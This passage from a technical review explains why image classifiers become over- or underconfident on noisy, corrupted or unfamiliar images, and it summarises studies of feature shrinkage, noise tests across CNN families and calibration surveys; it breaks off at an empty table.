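The loss is at its minimum only when the ratio f_k / p_k is the same for every class. Otherwise, moving a little probability towards a class with a higher ratio would lower the loss. Since the shares f_k and the probabilities p_k both add up to 1, that ratio is 1, so p_k = f_k. With K equally common classes, each gets a probability of 1/K. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are nearly balanced, so full reversion to the class shares would give a confidence of about 0.001.

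A network that reverts to the optimal constant solution can still be confident. If 90% of the training scans in a medical dataset are healthy, that solution gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9 for every input. The network could then be 90% confident that a patient was well, even if it got no information from a corrupted scan.

Kang and colleagues tested for reversion on eight datasets. One was CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted photographs. The rest included drawings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, office objects in different visual styles, unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, skin images from other countries, blurred faces and product reviews. The networks were ResNets with 18 to 50 layers, smaller convolutional networks and DistilBERT, a transformer for text. The study therefore offers no evidence on vision transformers, Inception, DenseNet, MobileNet or ImageNet-C.

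The researchers measured how far each test set had shifted by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, to compare the model's predictions with the optimal constant solution. As the shift increased, the predictions generally moved closer to that solution.

With balanced classes, this distance equals ln K minus the per-image entropy in nats. A smaller distance therefore means only that the softmax probabilities are more spread out, which can happen even as a network becomes more overconfident.

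In a balanced classifier, shrinking all the logits also makes the probabilities nearly equal, whether or not the network is reverting to a learned default. To distinguish these explanations, Kang and colleagues used models that predict a mean and a measure of spread. The optimal constant solution for these models has a large spread, and the predicted spread increased with the shift. Smaller outputs alone would not explain that increase.

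### How features shrink and constants take over

Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, which does not depend on the image. Kang and colleagues compared the size of Wφ on shifted and familiar images. In the later layers of a 20-layer ResNet, Wφ was smaller for noisy CIFAR-10 images than for clean ones, and it shrank further as the noise increased. The same pattern appeared in a small network on rotated digits and in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet drawings and renditions. It also appeared in small networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

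Their explanation is that a trained weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions in feature space. Features from familiar images lie mostly along those directions, while features from shifted images do so less and therefore shrink more when the matrix multiplies them. This shrinkage can compound from layer to layer. For example, if each of ten layers passed on 80% of the usual signal, about 11% would remain.

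As the input-driven part shrinks, the biases make up more of the output. To isolate the effect of the biases, the researchers set the input-driven part of a late layer to zero and ran the remaining layers. The output was close to the optimal constant solution.

Kang and colleagues also proved a version of the shrinkage for deep ReLU networks in a simplified two-class problem. Under idealized training, each layer's weights respond almost entirely to a single direction, so features with little component in that direction produce a small output. The researchers assume that the features of unfamiliar images are like this, and they support the assumption with their measurements.

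*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, offers a possible reason why the leftover constants resemble the best guess a network can make without using the input. Rubruck and colleagues proved that deep linear networks with bias terms learn this guess, called the optimal constant solution, before they learn to distinguish inputs. They observed the same early phase in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If later training leaves this default mostly in place, it could reappear when the image-specific signal fades. However, they studied the start of training, so their results don't establish that the default survives to the end.

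### Confidence as feature size and alignment

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, separate the two influences on confidence. Let z be the features that reach the last layer and w_k the weights of class k. If the biases are small,

logit_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ_k

where ‖z‖ is the length of the feature vector, which measures its size, and θ_k is the angle between the features and the class's weights. The cosine measures alignment. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Halving ‖z‖ halves every logit, just as a temperature of 2 does.

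Confidence has a simple approximation if all the class weights have equal length and point as far apart as possible, and if the features match the losing classes equally well. With s as the length of z times the length of the class weights, it is

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp[−s × (cos θ + 1/(K − 1))])

The following invented values show how size and alignment interact for 1,000 classes:

| Features | Size s | Alignment cos θ | Confidence |
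|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 20 | 0.70 | 0.999 |
| Smaller | 10 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Less aligned | 20 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Smaller and less aligned | 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Larger but less aligned | 30 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

In the ReLU theorem, confidence rises far along the ray because the features keep growing while their direction settles. In Kang and colleagues' mechanism, confidence collapses because the features shrink as they lose alignment with the weights. The last row shows an intermediate case, in which a corruption weakens the evidence for every class but enlarges the features enough to keep confidence from falling.

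Pearce and colleagues found that both size and alignment tended to fall when ResNet-18s received images from unrelated datasets. Their explanation is that convolutional filters respond most strongly to patterns they learned in training, which unfamiliar images contain less often and in unusual combinations. In one demonstration, they fed about 100 million random patterns to a network trained on tiny black-and-white digits. The patterns it classified most confidently all had features resembling those of digits.

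The researchers then estimated why ResNet-18 confidence sometimes failed to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. On average, the ranking score (AUROC) fell 11.6 percentage points short of perfect. They attributed 4.2 of those points either to images that got high confidence even though their features fell outside the training clusters, or to overlap between training classes. They attributed the other 7.4 to unfamiliar images with the same last-layer features as training images. This larger share depends on how well their statistical model of the features could separate the two groups, so a better model might reduce it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a 2025 paper, likewise argues that learned features may not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

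For corrupted images, this overlap is often desirable. If a grainy image of a dog produces the same features as a clean one, the network's confidence is justified. The overlap causes overconfidence when the grainy image produces the features of a clean image of a cat.

The arrangement of the class weights also affects how well confidence distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Pearce and colleagues trained a small LeNet on three digits, with the last-layer weights either frozen in various arrangements or trained freely. All the versions were about 99.5% accurate, but confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing well only when the weights were evenly spread or freely trained.

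### When networks converge and when they diverge

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results by arguing, without measurements, that they apply to different types of network. They expect divergence in networks that predict an unbounded number from a few input variables and have no normalization. They expect convergence in classifiers with high-dimensional inputs, because softmax limits the output, normalization limits the activations, and little except the biases affects the output when inputs are far from the training data.

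Softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, but they can approach it, as they do in the ReLU theorem. A bounded output can therefore converge to near-certainty as well as to equal probabilities.

The type of normalization also matters. Layer normalization subtracts the average of an input's features and divides by their spread, so doubling all the features leaves the result almost unchanged. After training, batch normalization normally uses stored values instead, which makes it an affine function, so larger features stay larger and the ReLU theorem still applies.

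Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalization can keep a network's output within a finite bound, however far the input is from the training data. Their theorem covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks that predict a number. Some training sets make the expected output of such networks grow without limit if they have no layer normalization. In their tests on simple curves, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalization levelled off.

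Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. If one class's logit is 15 higher than each of the other 999, the softmax gives that class a confidence of 0.9997. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that layer normalization gives no guarantee that holds for every set of weights that fits the training data. Their bound therefore depends on how training selects the weights as well as on the architecture.

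Many vision transformers apply layer normalization just before the last layer, which keeps the feature size nearly constant apart from a learned rescaling. Corruption might then lower their confidence mainly by reducing alignment. This hypothesis would not apply to standard versions of the four convolutional families.

### Corruptions that enlarge features

Noise and blur can have opposite effects on early features. A filter that detects edges has a response near zero on a smooth patch of sky. Independent noise makes that response positive in some places and negative in others, and ReLU keeps only the positive values. If the responses follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, their average after ReLU is about 0.4σ. Blur weakens the same filter's response by removing edges. Later layers may suppress or amplify these changes.

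Kang and colleagues found one such contrast in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blur made the network's features smaller and moved its predictions towards the constant. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, made the features larger and moved the predictions away from the constant. The network estimated higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suggest that it may have responded to rough texture as if it were wrinkles, which would mean the noise added misleading evidence rather than only removing evidence.

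Their other counterexample involved adversarial images of digits, which enlarged the features throughout the network. This is less surprising than the result for noise, because an attack searches for changes that match the weights.

Uncorrupted but unfamiliar images can also produce large features. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but only weakly activated the block before it. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that photographs from NINCO, which show objects outside ImageNet's classes, tend to produce larger features than ImageNet photographs. So although features tend to shrink on unfamiliar inputs, there are exceptions, and the result can depend on which layer researchers measure.

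### Hypotheses for the four families

No study cited above tests these mechanisms across ResNet, Inception, DenseNet and MobileNet with the same training recipe, so the following predictions are hypotheses based on how each family is built.

Skip connections in a ResNet may keep the signal from a noisy image from shrinking as quickly as it would in a plain stack of layers, because they add each block's input to its output even when the block responds weakly. This would favor larger features and higher confidence on noise, although high confidence would also require those features to match some class's weights at the last layer. However, Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in ResNets with 20 and 50 layers, so skip connections do not prevent reversion.

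DenseNets keep the outputs of earlier layers in separate channels instead of adding them together. Noise could therefore reach later layers directly, but those layers could also give the affected channels little weight. Training on clean photographs does not specifically favor such low weights, so the net effect is hard to predict.

Inception's larger filters may cancel some noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. A 5×5 filter that averaged its 25 inputs would cut the noise's standard deviation to a fifth, while a 1×1 filter would not average across pixels. But many trained filters respond to differences between neighboring pixels, which noise increases. Any advantage from larger filters should be weaker for blur and other damage that affects neighboring pixels together.

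The prediction for MobileNet is clearest in versions that use ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, such as MobileNetV2. Once an input is large enough, nearly every unit in the first layer stays at 0 or 6, so the outputs of the later layers stop changing as the input grows. Every class then has zero weight on every pixel, so the condition in the ReLU theorem fails and confidence need not approach 1.

Confidence could still settle at a high level. MobileNetV2 averages 1,280 final features, each of which cannot exceed 6, so the length of the feature vector cannot exceed about 215. That limit may be far too loose to restrain confidence. Rocha and colleagues show a similar problem with the sigmoid, another bounded activation. Their network for the curve x² levelled off near 20 and 23 outside its training range, although x² averages only 3 within that range. Su and colleagues could barely push the logits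 of a small MobileNet 40 points apart, which is consistent with a cap, but that network may instead have learned weaker features.

Yu and colleagues made the closest comparison of feature size, using one pretrained ImageNet network from each of three families. Feature size separated unfamiliar images well in VGG16, an older plain convolutional network, and in MobileNetV3, but poorly in ResNet-50. They attribute ResNet-50's poor result to its block structure with batch normalization. But MobileNetV3 also has batch normalization and skip connections, so those components alone cannot explain the difference. It also mostly replaces ReLU6 with an activation that has no upper limit, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of capping activations. With only one checkpoint per network, the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe.

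## Tests that feed noise to trained networks

In theory, a network could have high or low confidence on noise, so researchers have to test trained networks. Some add noise to photographs in steps, and others use images of pure noise. Many results include the class a network chose but not its confidence.

### Noise added to photographs

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues tested downloaded versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 against five people. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patterned mask, and had to choose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The researchers shifted each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a random amount up to a limit called the noise width.

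| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Width that left about 46% accuracy | Commonest answer at width 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | no strong favorite |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | dog (62.5%) |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | bottle (85.7%) |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | bottle (92.3%) |

People tolerated 3.5 to 6 times as much noise as the networks for about the same accuracy. At noise widths of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" for nearly every picture. The entropy of their answers was close to 0 bits, while an even spread over the 16 categories would give 4 bits. At a width of 0.6, people were right only about 17% of the time, but they still spread their answers over the categories.

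The category a network favored depended on the network and the kind of damage, and all three networks also favored certain categories when the researchers lowered the contrast. Geirhos and colleagues suggest, without having tested the idea, that the networks may respond to noise as if it were part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

A follow-up paper, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), covered 12 kinds of image damage and replaced AlexNet and VGG-16 with ResNet-152 and VGG-19. ResNet-152 also answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong uniform noise, so its skip connections and much greater depth did not prevent the collapse. With phase noise, which scrambles the positions of an image's wave patterns, it most often answered "dog" and "bird".

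The noise in these tests was stronger than the widths suggest. In the 2018 study, the researchers converted each picture to gray and cut its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. A shift of up to 0.1 in either direction is large when the picture covers a range of only about 0.3. Similar preparation may explain why AlexNet got just 70% right without noise in 2017, compared with 84% on full-contrast pictures.

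The 2018 study also trained new networks with nearly the same design as ResNet-50. A network trained on uniform noise did better than people on that noise. Another, trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise. Both networks had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training images.

### Images of nothing but noise

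In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) gave four pretrained networks 1,000 images of pure Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the response distribution, calculated from the published shares. The maximum possible entropy is 9.97 bits.

| Network | Commonest answer | Other answers | Entropy |
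|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | chain mail (99.3%) | prayer rug, doormat, chain | 0.07 bits |
| VGG-16 | doormat (98.9%) | sandbar, dishrag | 0.09 bits |
| DenseNet-121 | prayer rug (93.6%) | chain mail, nematode | 0.36 bits |
| ResNet-50 | window screen (78.8%) | jean (13.7%), tennis ball, armadillo, golf ball, goose | 1.05 bits |

Four CIFAR-10 networks gave similar results on 100 noise images. One DenseNet classified every image as a cat, one ResNet classified every image as a bird, and the other two networks classified some as cats and the rest as birds.

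Menn and colleagues call these favorites complementary classes. For ImageNet, they suggest that a network starts from classes made of simple shapes, such as grids and squares, and stays there if the image contains no further information. For CIFAR-10, they suggest that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures that they become the default for anything hard to identify. The two explanations are rather different, and both came after the results. A simpler possibility for ImageNet is that noise has a fine, repetitive texture, as chain mail and window screens do. The network would then be responding to evidence in the image instead of falling back on a default, although it's hard to see how this would explain the goose predictions.

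The similarity of noise images also helps explain why a network gives the same answer 1,000 times. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 random values, so two such images have almost identical overall statistics even though they differ at every point. ResNet, Inception and DenseNet average their final features over the whole image, which removes much of the remaining difference. Testing 1,000 of these images is therefore closer to repeating one test many times than to running 1,000 separate tests.

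### Why one class every time does not mean high confidence

These percentages don't measure confidence. Suppose a network gives "doormat" a logit of 0.1 and the other 999 classes a logit of about 0 on every noise image. If the logits vary by only about 0.01 between images, the network predicts "doormat" practically every time, but with a probability of just 0.0011. Another network might give "doormat" a logit of 12 and the other classes about 0, in which case it would also predict "doormat" every time, but with a confidence of 0.994.

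The first network is close to the optimal constant solution and the second is extremely overconfident, but Menn and colleagues' percentages would look the same for both.

How often a network picks a class depends on how large that class's lead is relative to the variation between images, while confidence depends on the size of the lead itself. A network could therefore split its answers between "window screen" and "jean" and still have a confidence of 0.994 in each one. ResNet-50's relatively low share of 78.8% is not evidence that it was less confident than BN-Inception.

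Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2017 that their networks were not falling back on the class frequencies in the training data, because the categories the networks favored did not match those frequencies. But a network whose softmax matched the class frequencies exactly would still choose the most common class every time, so its answers would not match the frequencies either. It is more useful to check whether the network's favorite is the most common class in the training data.

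In the 2018 study, ResNet-152 probably did not revert completely to a constant, nearly uniform softmax on noise. The researchers scored each of the 16 categories by adding up the probabilities of its ImageNet classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds but only a handful of bottle classes, so a nearly uniform softmax would produce the answer "dog". ResNet-152 answered "bottle", so its bottle classes must have had much higher probabilities on average than the dog breeds. This doesn't establish that the network was confident, because "bottle" could win with a total of 0.12 if "dog" had 0.10 and the other categories had less. A nearly uniform softmax could account for VGG-16's preference for "dog".

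Temperature scaling would not fix the repeated answers, because it leaves the top class unchanged. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tried sampling the network's answer from a softmax with a raised temperature. The answers became more varied, but accuracy fell sharply.

### Confidence on pure noise

A network can favor one class on noise and be highly confident in it. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* mentions one that classified roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses with high confidence, and NASNet-A's "window screen" answers are another example. Inception-v4 also had a favorite, "kite", but gave it a low average probability.

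An informal test makes the comparison for several networks on the same noise. Hamiel published it on the blog of the security company Kudelski Security, and a translated copy, *Deceiving neural networks with noise*, includes the code and the results. The test used five pretrained networks from PyTorch's library and 1,000 noise images:

| Network | Mean confidence | Range | Share of commonest answer | Different answers |
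|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.409 | 0.139–0.868 | 89.3% | 6 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.328 | 0.128–0.581 | 100% | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 0.227 | 0.075–0.438 | 97.8% | 4 |
| AlexNet | 0.147 | 0.061–0.329 | 94.2% | 2 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.020 | 0.006–0.199 | 15.5% | 55 |

ResNet-18 labeled all 1,000 images "jellyfish", but its average confidence was only about a third. DenseNet's labels varied more, and it was more confident. AlexNet used just two labels, with an average confidence of 0.15. Among the four networks with one dominant label, how often a network gave that label was a poor guide to its confidence.

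Inception-v3's confidence was about a twentieth of DenseNet's, but the gap is smaller in terms of logits. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other 999 classes, DenseNet's confidence of 0.409 corresponds to a top logit about 6.5 above the rest, and Inception-v3's 0.020 to one about 3.0 above. Halving DenseNet's logits would lower its confidence to about 0.026, so a difference in the overall scale of the logits could account for nearly all of the gap in confidence. That scale depends on training as well as architecture. One possible cause of the difference is label smoothing, which was part of the published Inception-v3 training recipe.

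A difference in scale would not explain why Inception-v3 chose 55 different classes, because it would not change which class scored highest for any image. The scores of the network's top classes must have been close together compared with how much they varied between images.

The test has several weaknesses. It used one checkpoint per architecture and did not include MobileNet. All the networks received images of 224 by 224 pixels, although Inception-v3 normally takes 299 by 299. The program draws Gaussian random numbers, multiplies them by 255 and stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. On most computers, values outside that range wrap around, which makes the noise almost perfectly uniform rather than Gaussian.

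Inception-v3's varied labels also contrast with those of BN-Inception, an earlier member of the family, which labeled almost every input "chain mail" in Menn and colleagues' test. The two tests used different noise, image preparation and weights, so we can't tell from them which of these differences mattered. Generalizing about how "Inception" networks behave on noise is therefore risky.

### Confidence as distortion increases

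A user is more likely to encounter a damaged photograph than pure noise, so it matters how confidence changes as a clean picture degrades until it is unrecognizable. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four networks (a version of AlexNet, the similar VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, varying noise, blur, contrast and two kinds of compression.

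Noise and blur reduced accuracy the most. Average accuracy was below 20% with noise of standard deviation 90, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than the other two as noise increased, possibly because they are deeper. JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

For some example pictures, Dodge and Karam also report what they call confidence, which fell for every network and every distortion as quality declined. However, this is the probability of the correct class, which may not be the class the network chose. One of their networks labelled a Persian cat "toy poodle" after slight blurring and "chow-chow" after slight noise. If the probability of "Persian cat" fell from 0.9 to 0.02, the probability of "toy poodle" could be 0.3 or 0.95. A network could therefore be severely overconfident in a wrong label even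 as the reported confidence fell.

They also looked at VGG-16's filter responses to the cat picture. Noise set off many filters in the first layer and also changed the responses in the last convolutional layer. Blur barely altered the first layer but strongly altered the last. This fits the idea that noise adds activity to early layers while blur removes it, though the evidence comes from a single picture.

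Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, measured the top softmax probability, which they expected to fall steadily as distortion increased. On ImageNet photographs, VGG-16's top probability fell steadily under JPEG compression but not under Gaussian noise or blur. On handwritten digits, a small LeNet's confidence fell steadily under blur but not under noise, and it could remain high even when the digits were badly distorted.

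They rescaled each curve so that clean images had a value of 1, so the curves show the direction of change but not the level of confidence. In Dodge and Karam's tests, VGG-16's accuracy declined over the same range of noise, up to a standard deviation of 100. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy therefore probably widened wherever its confidence stayed flat or rose.

Subramanya and colleagues compared softmax with another confidence measure. For each class, they fitted a bell curve to each logit using training images, then calculated how well a new image's logits fitted each class. Under Gaussian noise, this measure fell steadily for the same VGG-16, so the logits evidently contained signs of damage that were not reflected in the softmax probabilities. For example, if noise lowered every logit by the same amount, the softmax probabilities would not change, but the logits would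 no longer resemble those of any class. On blurred ImageNet pictures, the alternative did no better than softmax.

They also multiplied all the pixel values of one photograph by a constant. VGG-16's confidence rose from 0.879 at 0.7 times the original brightness to 0.925 at the original brightness and 0.969 at 1.3 times. They attribute this to larger inputs producing proportionally larger logits. The proportionality is exact only for a network without biases, and we can't tell from one photograph how general the effect is. But it occurs well within ordinary changes in brightness, whereas the proof about ReLU networks concerns inputs scaled up without limit.

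### Higher confidence at equal accuracy

In all the tests so far, distortion changes accuracy and confidence together, so it is hard to tell whether confidence responds to anything except difficulty. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, avoided this problem by raising the contrast of images, which makes a task easier, while also increasing the variability or the competing pattern, which makes it harder. They call the combination stimulus energy, and they chose the amounts to keep accuracy at about 70%.

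The images were patterns of stripes, and the task was always to decide whether the stripes leaned clockwise or counterclockwise. There were three versions:

- Eight striped patches appeared together, and the network had to judge their average direction. Higher energy meant stronger contrast and more varied directions.
- Two sets of stripes lay on top of each other, and the network had to judge the direction of the stronger set. Higher energy meant more contrast in both.
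- A single patch appeared under noise. Higher energy meant more contrast and more noise.

Shekhar and Rahnev trained 25 instances each of a small 4-layer network, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 10,000 images per task. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights. Each instance then classified 1,000 new images at each of three energy levels. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the levels, but confidence rose with energy in all three architectures and all three tasks. In most cases, average confidence was above 0.9 and exceeded accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Temperature scaling did not remove the effect of energy.

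People show the same pattern in similar experiments. A popular explanation is that they base their confidence on the evidence for their choice and neglect the evidence against it. The networks had no such rule built in, so something simpler can produce the effect.

Shekhar and Rahnev's account is that energy increases both signal and variance. Suppose the last layer produces one number x, which is positive for "clockwise" and negative for "counterclockwise". For clockwise images, x follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and for counterclockwise images the mean is −μ. Then

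accuracy = Φ(μ/σ)

confidence on one image = 1 / (1 + exp(−|x|))

where Φ(μ/σ) is the share of the bell curve that lies on the correct side of zero. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of μ to σ, while confidence depends on how far x is from zero. If μ and σ both double, accuracy stays the same and every x moves twice as far out. Invented values show the size of the effect:

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Accuracy | Average confidence |
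|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1 | 70% | 0.69 |
| 1.05 | 2 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 2.10 | 4 | 70% | 0.89 |
| 4.20 | 8 | 70% | 0.94 |

The measurements matched this account. In every network and every task, the outputs for the two directions moved further apart and became more spread out as energy rose. The table also suggests why a single temperature does not help. Dividing every x by 4 would make the third row well calibrated, with a confidence of 0.69, but would leave the fourth row at 0.80.

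The networks' confidence rose in the same way in an extra test with colored dots. The networks classified the average color as closer to red or blue, and higher energy meant stronger and more varied colors. People's confidence tends to fall on such tasks, so the networks' resemblance to people is limited.

The effect appeared in both a 4-layer network and a 50-layer network with skip connections, so it is unlikely to depend on one particular design. The experiment was not designed to rank architectures. The networks had different output scales, and each checkpoint had been adapted to a two-way choice between artificial patterns.

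Ordinary corruption usually adds noise without adding contrast. Shekhar and Rahnev tested the two parts of the energy change separately in the 4-layer network. Increasing variability alone moved the average outputs for the two directions closer together and widened the spread around each average. The first change lowers confidence and the second raises it, so the net effect depends on their sizes. If noise halved the mean in the third row of the table to 1.05 and raised the standard deviation from 4 to 5, accuracy would fall from 70% to 58%, while average confidence would rise slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90.

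## Surveys of pretrained networks at rising corruption severity

The noise tests each covered only a few downloaded networks, so one unusual checkpoint could change the ranking. Surveys reduce that risk by running many public checkpoints on the same images. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families on clean ImageNet photographs, the 75 test sets of ImageNet-C and three sets of uncorrupted but unusual pictures. They concluded that architecture probably has a large influence on calibration. Researchers have since found convolutional networks that are about as well calibrated as transformers, and large differences between checkpoints that share an architecture.

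### Calibration error at each severity

The main comparisons in the 2021 survey use 28 networks from eight families. Vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixers did best. An MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, as a ViT does, but combines information from different patches with fully connected layers instead of attention. The ResNets include BiT, which was pretrained on large labelled collections, and SimCLR, which was pretrained without labels. ResNeXt-WSL, a close relative of ResNet, was trained on social media images with their hashtags as labels. The 28 networks include no Inception, DenseNet or MobileNet models.

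As severity rose, accuracy fell and expected calibration error (ECE) generally increased, but ECE increased more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. The same pattern held after temperature scaling on clean images, so the advantage doesn't come only from how over- or underconfident the networks were on clean images.

A slower increase in ECE could also mean just that accuracy fell more slowly, since a network that makes more mistakes has more room to be overconfident. To check this, Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for each combination of network and test set, and fitted a curve to each family:

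ECE = a × (error rate)^k

With invented values of a = 0.3 and k = 2, the curve ECE = a × (error rate)^k gives an ECE of 0.012 at an error rate of 0.2, 0.048 at 0.4 and 0.108 at 0.6. The curve fitted some families closely, including ResNeXt-WSL. ECE rose with error rate in every family, but consistent differences between the families remained.

A few years later, some newer networks showed the opposite trend. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, ran six public checkpoints on ImageNet-C, including its four extra corruption types, and averaged the results at each severity:

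| Checkpoint | Type | Pretraining before standard ImageNet | ECE as severity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | none | rose |
| Swin-S3-B | transformer | none | rose |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | ImageNet-21k | rose |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | ImageNet-22k | fell |
| BEiT-B/16 | transformer | ImageNet-22k, partly with hidden patches | fell |
| EVA-S/14 | transformer | ImageNet-22k, with hidden patches | fell |

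ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for the full ImageNet collection, which has about 14 million images. Pretraining with hidden patches means covering parts of each image and training the network to fill them in. Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer.

ResNet, Swin and ViT went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the corruption became more severe. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA started out underconfident, and their expected calibration error (ECE) fell even though they made more mistakes. On clean images, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038.

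The same contrast appeared on uncorrupted pictures. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs collected in the same way as the original but harder for most networks, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, ECE rose sharply for the older networks and stayed fairly steady for the newer ones.

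### Networks that start underconfident

A network that starts underconfident can appear to improve under corruption even if it responds to corruption exactly as other networks do. Suppose that two networks each lose 0.75 points of mean confidence for every point of accuracy they lose. Then

confidence gap = starting gap + 0.25 × points of accuracy lost

In the invented values below, the first network starts 9 points underconfident and the second starts 4 points overconfident. These gaps are close to the ECEs of ConvNeXt and ViT on clean images.

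| Accuracy lost | First network: accuracy and confidence | First network: gap | Second network: accuracy and confidence | Second network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86%, 77% | −9 | 82%, 86% | +4 |
| 10 | 76%, 69.5% | −6.5 | 72%, 78.5% | +6.5 |
| 20 | 66%, 62% | −4 | 62%, 71% | +9 |
| 36 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 46%, 59% | +13 |
| 50 | 36%, 39.5% | +3.5 | 32%, 48.5% | +16.5 |

Both gaps rise by 12.5 points over the table. If each network errs in the same direction at every level of confidence, ECE equals the size of the gap. In that case, the first network's ECE falls from 0.09 to zero and then rises, while the second's climbs from 0.04 to 0.165. Someone who saw only the ECE curves would think the first network coped far better with corruption.

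Hekler and colleagues explain their falling ECE curves this way, and their ImageNet-V2 figures fit the explanation well. If the older networks were overconfident on both the original and the new photographs, and the newer networks were underconfident on both, then the changes in ECE mean that the gap rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. These ranges overlap, so the two groups may have responded similarly to the new photographs.

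The offset may not fully explain the difference between networks under stronger shifts. Hekler and colleagues report that confidence rose less, relative to accuracy, in the newer networks than in the older ones, and that ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely corrupted images. This could be a real advantage of the newer networks, or it could reflect a smaller loss of accuracy. The comparison was made at equal severity rather than at equal losses of accuracy, as Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu did for a single ResNet-50.

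Minderer and colleagues had already seen this offset in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent in 2021. They warned that the confidence of such networks happens to suit a high level of corruption but is further off on clean and mildly corrupted images, so the networks are not better calibrated in general. They suspected that the family's initial underconfidence came from label smoothing, which they say no other family in the survey used.

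A falling ECE is therefore weak evidence that a network handles corruption well. The signed confidence gap is more informative, as is ECE measured after correcting the network's underconfidence on clean images. When Hekler and colleagues corrected EVA this way, its ECE at the two highest severities was higher than the uncorrected network's.

### Size and accuracy

Guo and colleagues suggested in 2017 that larger networks are worse calibrated. In their 2021 survey, Minderer and colleagues found that this held for most model families on clean images, but the effect was small. For example, a ViT with an error rate of 0.194 had an ECE of 0.010, while a larger ViT with an error rate of 0.118 had an ECE of 0.017.

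In most families, the larger networks were worse calibrated than the smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones, especially after temperature scaling. ResNeXt-WSL was an exception, since its larger versions had lower error rates and ECE on clean images too. Both error rate and ECE rose more slowly with severity in the larger networks, so a user who expects corrupted images has little reason to choose a small network for its calibration on clean ones.

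In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 public ImageNet classifiers on clean images. Overall, ECE had almost no correlation with either accuracy or the number of parameters, which agrees with the weak correlation that Hesse and colleagues found in 2025. Within single families, however, the correlations were often strong, and their direction depended on the family. More accurate networks were almost always worse calibrated in RegNetY, a convolutional family, but usually better calibrated in XCiT, a transformer family.

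This survey includes Inception, DenseNet and MobileNet. The table gives rank correlations within each family. A positive value means that more accurate or larger networks were better calibrated.

| Family | Networks | Accuracy and calibration | Parameters and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
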